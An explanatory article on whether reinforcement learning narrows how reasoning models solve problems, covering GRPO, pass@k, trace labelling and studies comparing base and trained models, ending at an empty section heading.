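# Reasoning-Pattern Collapse: Whether Reinforcement Learning Narrows How Reasoning Models Solve Problems

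## How reasoning models are trained, and what a reasoning pattern is

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made them well known. Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that, as a side effect of this training, a model's attempts at a problem tend to look more alike and rely on a few approaches even where others would succeed. Researchers disagree about how far this narrowing goes, partly because their studies measure different things under the same name.

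Most of the public evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Developers of the strongest commercial models publish little about how they train them, so it is uncertain whether any given finding applies to those models.

### The training stages

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example of the usual training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The next stage, "midtraining", uses a further 100 billion tokens, concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The developers deliberately included thinking traces in this stage, so the model sees written-out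 reasoning well before reinforcement learning begins.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token in them, given the tokens before it. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter thinking version of Olmo 3 imitated about 2.3 million traces generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) used far fewer examples, between 256 and 1,560 per task, and only to teach the model a fixed answer format.

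The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Olmo 3 has a step just before this stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two responses. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots took its reward from a second network that estimated how much people would like a response. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with a reference answer and typically returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests.

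*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. DeepSeek skipped SFT on the hypothesis that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit exploration. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer, with more reflection and more attempts at alternatives. The traces also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1 itself DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of "cold-start" examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe.

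DeepSeek observed its model trying alternatives within single responses, but a model can do this in every response and still produce responses that closely resemble one another. "Base model" here means the model before the RLVR stage under study. In some experiments that model has only been pretrained, and in others it has also been trained to imitate millions of traces. Any difference between a finished reasoning model and the pretrained one may therefore come from SFT rather than RLVR.

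### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR, and the one DeepSeek used for R1. For each problem the model produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts; DeepSeek sampled 16 per question. The checker assigns each rollout a reward r, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

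The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a pointless one.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

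The two correct rollouts both get +1.73, even if one set up an equation and the other worked backwards from the answer, because the formula doesn't depend on the method used.

When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the problem contributes no learning signal from its rewards in that step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the first update on a problem equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the average correct rollout and the average wrong one. The standard deviation peaks at 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong.

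Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using another team's records of how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved each one. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. This figure is for a fixed model, and the share changes during training as the model improves.

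In response, *DAPO* (2025) introduced a version of GRPO that samples more problems than it needs and discards those with unanimous groups. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues likewise filled each training batch only with groups that produce a signal. They also did not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25. "GRPO" therefore refers to several related procedures, and results from one may not transfer exactly to another.

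Clipping and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty also restrain the update. Clipping removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio in one go. The KL penalty subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows as the model's probabilities depart from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. This could help preserve the base model's range of behaviour, but the restraint is often slight in practice. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did. The objective that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 has no KL term.

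### Counting successes and measuring spread

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot reveal whether a model has a second way to succeed when its usual one fails. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

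pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. In the group above, n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 4 there are 70 possible selections, of which 15 consist entirely of wrong attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, about 79%. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 25% and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 68%. The shortcut is biased: averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, it comes out too low. Benchmarks report the average of the estimate over all their problems.

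Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 8 the first still scores 50% and the second scores more than 99%. Because of gaps like this, falling pass@k has become a standard sign of narrowing. The evidence is indirect, because pass@k counts successes regardless of how the model reached them. The score also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

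Entropy measures spread more directly. For a set of options with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. If a model uses three methods equally often, the entropy over them is 1.58 bits; if it uses them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, the entropy is 0.57 bits. Training logs usually report entropy over the next token, while other studies compute it over final answers or methods, and one of these can change without the others. For example, a model that always uses the same method but phrases it in a hundred different ways has high token entropy but zero entropy over methods.

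### Patterns and paths

A reasoning pattern is a way of working that a model can apply to many different problems. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines three, which together cover about 98% of the traces classified in the paper. In direct solution, the model works step by step and answers without checking. In reflection and verification, it reviews its work and corrects any errors it finds before answering. In exploring multiple solutions, it tries several approaches and selects or combines them. A one-line instruction at the end of the prompt can request any of the three. The pattern a model uses without such an instruction is its default pattern.

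A solution path, by contrast, is a particular method for a particular problem. Suppose a customer buys 12 items for $36, some of them pens at $2 each and the rest notebooks at $5 each, and we want to find the number of notebooks. One path uses algebra. If n is the number of notebooks, then 5n + 2(12 − n) = 36, so n = 4. Another path starts by assuming that all 12 items are pens. They would cost $24, which is $12 too little, and replacing a pen with a notebook adds $3, so four of the items must be notebooks.

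Suppose one trace solves the equation and then confirms that eight pens and four notebooks come to $36, while another reasons by swaps and makes the same check. They take different paths but share a pattern, reflecting and verifying. A third trace that solves the equation and stops there takes the same path as the first, but its pattern is direct solution. A fourth that works the problem both ways and compares the results uses two paths within one pattern, exploring multiple solutions.

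The two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, all eight rollouts on the pens problem check their work, four using algebra and four using swaps. After training, all eight use algebra but only four check their work. The number of paths has fallen from two to one while the number of patterns has risen from one to two, so whether a researcher reports narrowing depends on which they count.

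Published work does not distinguish between these terms. Chen, Li and Zou's "reasoning patterns" include both a general habit (verifying after each step) and a method specific to their geometry problems (merging inequalities into groups). On their long arithmetic task, a pattern is the number of lines over which the model spreads the calculation. Other researchers write only of "diversity", which may mean diversity of patterns, paths, final answers or wording. A finding about one of these may not hold for another, so it matters which one each study counts.

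### Three readings of the same change

A behaviour that becomes less frequent after RLVR may have disappeared from the model or only become rare. It may also have been replaced, problem by problem, by something that works better. Hu and colleagues describe a literature divided on closely related points. Some of the studies they survey conclude that reinforcement learning compresses what the base model could already do, while another reports solutions from trained models that the base model never produced.

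It takes many samples to tell whether training has removed a pattern or only made it rare. A pattern that appears in 20% of rollouts will show up at least once in eight samples about 83% of the time. If training cuts its frequency to one in a thousand, that chance drops below 1%, so an experimenter who draws eight samples will almost always conclude that the pattern has vanished. With a thousand samples, the chance of seeing it is about 63%. Prompting is another test. If the pattern returns when the model is instructed to use it, it was still available, even if the model no longer used it by default.

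Better selection is harder to separate from narrowing, because the same change can be both. Chen, Li and Zou found that after RLVR their models shifted towards the patterns with the highest success rates, while the success rate within a given pattern sometimes barely changed. This shift raises accuracy on a task where one pattern has the highest average success rate. But the model will then fail problems that only another pattern would have solved, unless it can still recognise them and switch patterns.

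## Labelling the reasoning traces of trained models

The most direct way to find out which reasoning patterns a model uses is to read its traces and sort them. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers usually have another language model sort them, using a prompt that lists the categories. The results depend partly on how the researchers drew up that list.

### The default pattern

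Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from seven reasoning models on mathematics and science problems and gave each trace a single label. Direct solution, reflection and verification, and exploring multiple solutions together covered 98% of the traces, but the split among the three was very uneven. Reflection and verification was the default in most of the models, especially on science problems. In a separate count on the 2024 AIME, it accounted for 87.5% of the traces from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B ("Nemotron 1.5B" below), a small Nvidia model.

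The 98% figure is weak evidence of concentration because the three categories cover nearly every possibility by definition. A trace can try more than one approach, try one and check the work, or try one without checking. The figure would therefore be high even for a model with very varied habits. The uneven split among the three categories is better evidence.

It is also unclear which categories the labeller used. The paper's appendix names five: the three main categories, analogy, and reverse thinking (working backwards from the goal). The labelling prompt, printed a page later, lists only the three main categories and "Others". The difference matters because each trace gets only one label. Under the printed prompt, a trace that works backwards and then checks the result would probably count as reflection and verification, so its label would not show the unusual method.

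Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration to training recipes that favour a few dominant patterns. Their survey can't establish this because it covers only finished models, with no traces from before those models had reinforcement learning. Their later experiments include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It explored multiple solutions in 16.1% of its traces on the 2024 AIME and 10.0% on the 2025 AIME. Nemotron 1.5B, which did have reinforcement learning, had the same rate on the 2025 problems. Reinforcement learning may have shaped the R1 traces that the distilled model copied, but the distilled model picked up the habit through supervised fine-tuning.

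### Imposing a pattern with a prompt

A dominant pattern is a problem only if another pattern would sometimes have worked better. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a one-line instruction to each problem, asking for one of the three patterns, and compared the scores with those obtained without the instruction. Besides the two AIME exams, they used MATH-500, which contains mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts per problem.

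| Model and benchmark | No instruction (default) | Direct | Reflection | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH-500 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, GPQA | 40.5 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
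| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 47.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 47.5 |

On AIME 2024, Nemotron 1.5B did best when the prompt asked it to explore, which fits the claim that its default is not optimal. But the test has only 30 problems. With four attempts at each, exploring got 66 of 120 answers right and the default got 64, a lead of 1.7 points. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6.5 points. The real error is probably smaller, because every instruction was tested on the same problems, but the lead could easily be chance. The 13.3-point gap between exploring and direct solution is less likely to be.

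The default score for Nemotron 1.5B on AIME 2025 is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues report 33.3 in this comparison and 35.8 in their main results. With the higher score, the default beats all three instructions.

Each MATH-500 score is based on 2,000 answers, so these results are much steadier. The instruction to explore lowered the distilled model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.2% to 90.3%, or about 58 fewer correct answers. This is the clearest effect of any instruction in the table except direct solution.

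The instructions may also change more than the pattern. The one for direct solution asks for a concise answer as well as no self-criticism, so its low scores may come from shorter reasoning rather than from the lack of checking. Nemotron 1.5B already reflected and verified in 87.5% of its AIME 2024 traces, so the reflection instruction should have made little difference, yet the model's score fell by seven answers. Whether the cause was chance or the instruction's wording, that drop is more than three times as large as exploring's lead over the default. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the models followed the instructions.

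Their strongest conclusion is that a model able to choose the right pattern for each problem would do substantially better. They infer this from a different calculation, a "Best" score that uses the most accurate pattern for each question. They plot this score for two larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B.

However, they don't mention using separate attempts to choose the best pattern and to score it. If they used the same four attempts for both, luck would inflate the score. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time under every pattern, so the choice makes no difference. With four attempts under each of three patterns, the best of the three results will average about 71%. Problems that the model always or never solves add no inflation, so the overall effect depends on how many problems lie in between. A fair test would use one set of attempts to choose the pattern and fresh ones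 to score it. Without that, the "Best" score is better read as a ceiling on the benefit of choosing well among these patterns. Wang and colleagues then trained models to choose better, which provides evidence separate from this calculation.

### Labels before and after reinforcement learning

Chen, Li and Zou compared models before and after RLVR, which the survey did not do. They have since revised the work for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference under the title *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*.

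In two experiments they did the training themselves, starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. One task was an easy version of Countdown, in which the model must reach a target by adding and subtracting given numbers. For example, given 1, 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 9, it could answer 7 + 2. After a short round of SFT, they ran 5,000 steps of RLVR. They sampled 64 responses to each of 256 questions from the model before and after RLVR. The patterns they found included starting with the largest numbers and adjusting with smaller ones, and looking directly for a pair that hits the target.

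The other task was to evaluate long expressions with nested brackets. One or two lines of working counted as the first pattern, three or four as the second, and so on. A program can count lines, so this experiment doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

For harder mathematics, Chen, Li and Zou took problems from the MATH benchmark and changed the numbers to make 32 versions of each. One problem is to find how many coins were in some bags before a redistribution; another is to count the possible whole-number lengths of a triangle's third side. They sampled 64 responses per version from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from a 7-billion-parameter model that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with RLVR. The revised paper adds problems in algebra, calculus and probability.

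Across these tasks, the models shifted towards their most successful patterns. To test whether the models had also become better at carrying out each pattern, Chen, Li and Zou took the opening of a response from the base model, long enough to commit it to a pattern, and had each model finish it. Because the pattern was fixed, any remaining difference came from execution. The success rates often stayed about the same, so much of the improvement on these tasks came from which patterns the models chose.

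If so, the improvement may depend on only a few decisions within each response. The revised paper also examines individual tokens and concludes that reinforcement learning mainly changes a sparse set of critical ones. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a separate analysis from a team at Alibaba, supports this conclusion. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses, the base model recovered the gains from training. When they inserted a few of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses, performance fell to the base level. Neither result shows that the critical tokens are the ones that select a reasoning pattern, but both are consistent with a model changing its approach while keeping most of its behaviour.

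The starting point matters too. On the long arithmetic task, Chen, Li and Zou began RLVR from models whose SFT data contained different mixes of patterns. Some runs moved quickly to the most successful pattern, and others struggled for a while before reaching it. The same reward can therefore produce different patterns for a good part of training, depending on what the model did beforehand. (They also prove theorems about when each course occurs.)

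The evidence that RLVR caused the shift is stronger on some tasks than others. On Countdown and long arithmetic, Chen, Li and Zou compared the same model before and after training. On the MATH problems, they treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point for a SimpleRL-Zoo model, but SimpleRL-Zoo applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. The two 7-billion-parameter models probably share a pretrained base, and some of the difference between them may come from the instruction tuning that only one of them received. In a comparison of larger models, QwQ-32B also mostly used the patterns that had worked best for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. However, that comparison used one question from each of four tasks, with 64 responses from each model, and Chen, Li and Zou could not measure QwQ's success rate within each pattern.

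### Where labels go wrong

On every task except arithmetic, Chen, Li and Zou had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, define the categories. It grouped a sample of the studied model's responses from before RLVR into exactly five patterns, then assigned every response from before and after training to one of the five. The classification prompt has no "other" option, so the labeller would have had to assign any new pattern created by training to an existing category. The procedure can therefore detect a shift among existing patterns but not a new pattern, so it cannot support the stronger claim that RLVR only selects among patterns the model already had.

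The categories can also overlap. One algebra problem asks how many new cans can eventually be made from 200 old ones if six old cans make one new can. The patterns that DeepSeek-V3 found include "iterative floor division with leftover tracking" and "recursive recycling with aggregated leftovers". A correct solution has to do both. It divides 200 by 6 to get 33 cans with 2 left over, adds these to get 35, and repeats the process until it has made 39 new cans. A labeller choosing between the two descriptions may be responding mainly to wording. Both descriptions are also closer to solution paths than to reasoning patterns, although the prompt asked for ways of thinking that apply to any problem.

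A label can also contain part of the outcome. The triangle problem gives sides of 4 and 7 centimetres and says that all three sides differ. Seven whole-number lengths for the third side satisfy the triangle inequality, but two of them are 4 and 7, so the answer is five. One of the patterns for this problem is checking that all three sides differ. Applying this check properly gives the right answer and forgetting it gives seven, so the pattern's high success rate is partly built into its definition. A shift towards the pattern may mean that the model has learned to read the question more carefully. Chen, Li and Zou acknowledge that the precision and interpretability of their patterns need further validation.

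Labelling errors can bias a result in either direction. If the true share of reflection rises from 20% to 90% during training, and the labeller mislabels one in ten traces of each kind, the measured share will rise only from 26% to 82%. Random errors therefore make the change look smaller than it was. They can also hide the disappearance of a pattern. If the labeller wrongly marks 3% of other traces as exploring, the measured share of exploring will never fall much below 3%. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they could create the appearance of a shift that never happened. For example, reasoning traces often grow longer during RLVR, and a labeller might treat length or phrases such as "let me check" as signs of reflection. Comparing a few hundred labels from before and after training with human judgements would reveal most of these problems. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

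### What reflection does

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a labelling model for a narrower task and checks its labels against human judgement. The model marks each line of a trace that states a candidate answer. Everything between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection, and a program checks whether each candidate is correct. People reviewed 426 of the marked candidates, from 100 traces, and judged 94% of them to be correctly marked. Changing the labelling model or the prompt barely changed where the first candidate appeared. The human check covers only marked lines, so it doesn't show how many candidates the model missed.

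The study covered eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks, using 3,427 rollouts from each model. Most of the evidence on narrowing comes from models far smaller than the largest of these. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. This pattern held for all eight models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four distilled.

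Reflection, the text after the first candidate answer, took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2025 the loss was 5.8 points, so reflection does have some value on hard problems, although the detector may have caused part of the loss by stopping the model at the wrong place.

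Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The first-answer accuracy of MiroMind-M1, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by just 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. In both this study and that of Chen, Li and Zou, much of the gain comes before any correction. But Kang and colleagues did not label the methods that led to the first answers, so the better first answers could come from choosing a better approach or from carrying out the same one more accurately.

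Given these findings, a model that defaults to "reflection and verification" may, in many traces, be solving the problem directly and then restating or rechecking the result, rather than finding and fixing errors. Two of Wang and colleagues' three categories may therefore differ less in behaviour than their names suggest.

The two studies define reflection differently, though. Kang and colleagues count reflection only after the first candidate answer, so a model that notices a mistake halfway through its algebra and starts again has not reflected by their definition. A reflection that confirms an answer may also use a different method. On the pens and notebooks problem, a trace that solves the equation and then reaches four notebooks again by swapping pens contains a confirmatory reflection. Wang and colleagues' labeller could reasonably label the same trace as exploring multiple solutions.

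Such second routes may matter for training even if they rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues made six training sets by cutting traces off at the first through sixth candidate answers, and fine-tuned two models on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems: 3,405 for traces with six candidates, against 6,754 for traces with one. Models trained on the longer traces still scored 4.05 points higher on average, and 3.75 of those points came from more accurate first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose a model to different ways of solving the same problem, but they did not measure how varied the methods were. Raising the share of training traces in which a reflection corrects a mistake did not make the models better at correcting their own mistakes.

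### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from models that handle only text. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared base and RL-trained versions of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters as the base models. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 40.1% with one attempt, while Vision-R1, an RL-trained model built on it, averaged 49.1%. When a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct, the base model averaged 56.5% and Vision-R1 52.8%. Vision-R1 still led slightly by this measure on one of the six benchmarks, MathVerse, at 56.1% against 55.2%.

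The single attempts used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, while the four attempts used a temperature of 1.0, so any difference between their results could come from the decoding method as well as the number of attempts. Vision-R1 also went through SFT on reasoning traces before its reinforcement learning, and either stage could have narrowed its responses.

Tian and colleagues also read the responses to some of the problems that the trained model failed. On a geometry problem, Vision-R1 set up equations in every attempt and made algebra errors, whereas the base model sometimes used a simpler verification strategy. When asked to count a large number of objects, the trained model listed them one by one, while the base model sometimes reached the answer faster by elimination. These differences in solution path illustrate what a model could lose through narrowing.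 But they don't show how often this happens, because the examples come from problems on which the trained model failed and the base model had a method that worked. Examples drawn only from problems that the base model failed might show the opposite.

Tian and colleagues trained the two base models with GRPO to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT. They measured the variety of the models' responses by generating ten per problem, converting each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content), and averaging the distance between pairs. The distance fell sharply within the first 20 training steps, when the models had seen only a little of the data, and stayed low afterwards. Tian and colleagues conclude that GRPO discards most strategies before the models have learned much. However, they did not label the strategies at each step. Embeddings also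 reflect wording and layout, so some of the early fall may come from responses settling into a common format.

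## Sampling the same problems many times before and after training

Unlike labels and embeddings, repeated sampling doesn't depend on a judgement about which traces count as alike. Researchers draw hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem from a model before and after RLVR, and a program checks the answers. If the trained model can no longer solve a problem that its base model sometimes solved, training has made correct solutions to that problem too rare to find in practice.

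### Base models catch up at large k

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which made the comparison that much later work responds to. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that SimpleRL-Zoo had trained using GRPO. SimpleRL-Zoo had skipped SFT, so SFT cannot explain the differences. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest, at a temperature of 0.6.

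The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models from other groups, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led their base models by nearly 30% on AIME 2024 at one attempt but eventually fell behind as k increased. The pattern was much the same for code generation and for questions about images.

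Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The scores are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
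| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. At step 150, the model's pass@256 on MATH-500 was still slightly above its base model's. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@256 ended slightly above the base model's on both test sets. So RLVR does not always reduce coverage, at least early on.

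*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar timing for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct traces for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems whose answers a model could guess, the base model had at least one sound trace for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

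Such checks are difficult. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them uses a sound method but contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer, 73, is right.

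Yue and colleagues conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in their base models, but their most direct evidence covers only two AIME problems. For these, they took 16 responses from a trained model and found that the base model assigned them about as much probability as its own more typical responses. This suggests that the trained model's usual solutions to those two problems were not new, but it cannot rule out new solutions elsewhere.

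*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers identified 29 GSM8K problems that the model, under greedy decoding, got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times per problem, it solved each one at least once. But its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were not very hard for it.

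### Counting gains and losses separately

A change in pass@k is a net figure, so it doesn't show whether training both gained some problems and lost others, as it can. Yue and colleagues list the AIME 2024 problems that one pair of models solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a similar list of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

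Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, extended this kind of accounting to thousands of problems; the current version of their paper dates from October 2026. They give both models the same number of attempts and sort the problems into four groups. A problem is preserved if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the base model does, and never solved if neither does. Two rates summarise the counts:

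retention rate = preserved / (preserved + lost)

discovery rate = gained / (preserved + gained)

The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model still solves. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved problems that the base model did not solve.

One of the models is ProRL-1.5B-v2, a version of Nemotron 1.5B, whose traces Wang and colleagues labelled. It preserved 2,388 problems, gained 48 and lost 175, and neither it nor its base model solved another 793. Its retention rate is therefore 2,388/2,563 (93.2%), and its discovery rate is 48/2,436 (2.0%). The table gives results for this model and five others.

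| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1% | 0.3% |
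| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1% | 0.6% |

Some problems would count as gained or lost by chance, because two runs of the same model would often differ on problems it rarely solves. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, losses outnumber gains by more than three to one, which is far too lopsided to be luck.

The ratio also depends on how many problems the base model could already solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model had solved three-quarters of the problems. The trained model lost 6.8% of those and gained 5.7% of the rest. On mathematics alone, it lost 62 of 1,411 problems (4.4%) and gained 9 of 136 (6.6%). Coverage still fell in both cases, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low discovery rate partly reflects how few problems the base model had left unsolved.

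The two 14-billion-parameter models retained nearly everything, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be chance. Their size may not be the reason, because they also had different training recipes, and Wu and colleagues gave them half as many attempts per problem and left out one of the coding benchmarks. With fewer attempts, some rare solutions that training removed would not have shown up in the base model either.

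Wu and colleagues compared RLVR with SFT by training the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath-103K dataset with each method separately, using DAPO as the RLVR algorithm. At 256 attempts per problem, SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks. DAPO solved one more problem than the base model on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025, but lost coverage on the other four. On OlympiadBench, the base model solved 78.2% of the problems, the SFT model 81.8% and the DAPO model 72.9%. On Minerva, the figures were 63.2%, 66.9% and 55.1%. With one attempt per problem, however, DAPO beat SFT on Minerva, 40.8% to 36.0%.

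However, only SFT used written solutions, which can show a model approaches it would rarely find alone. Yue and colleagues found something similar with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's at every k they tested.

### The case that RLVR makes new problems solvable

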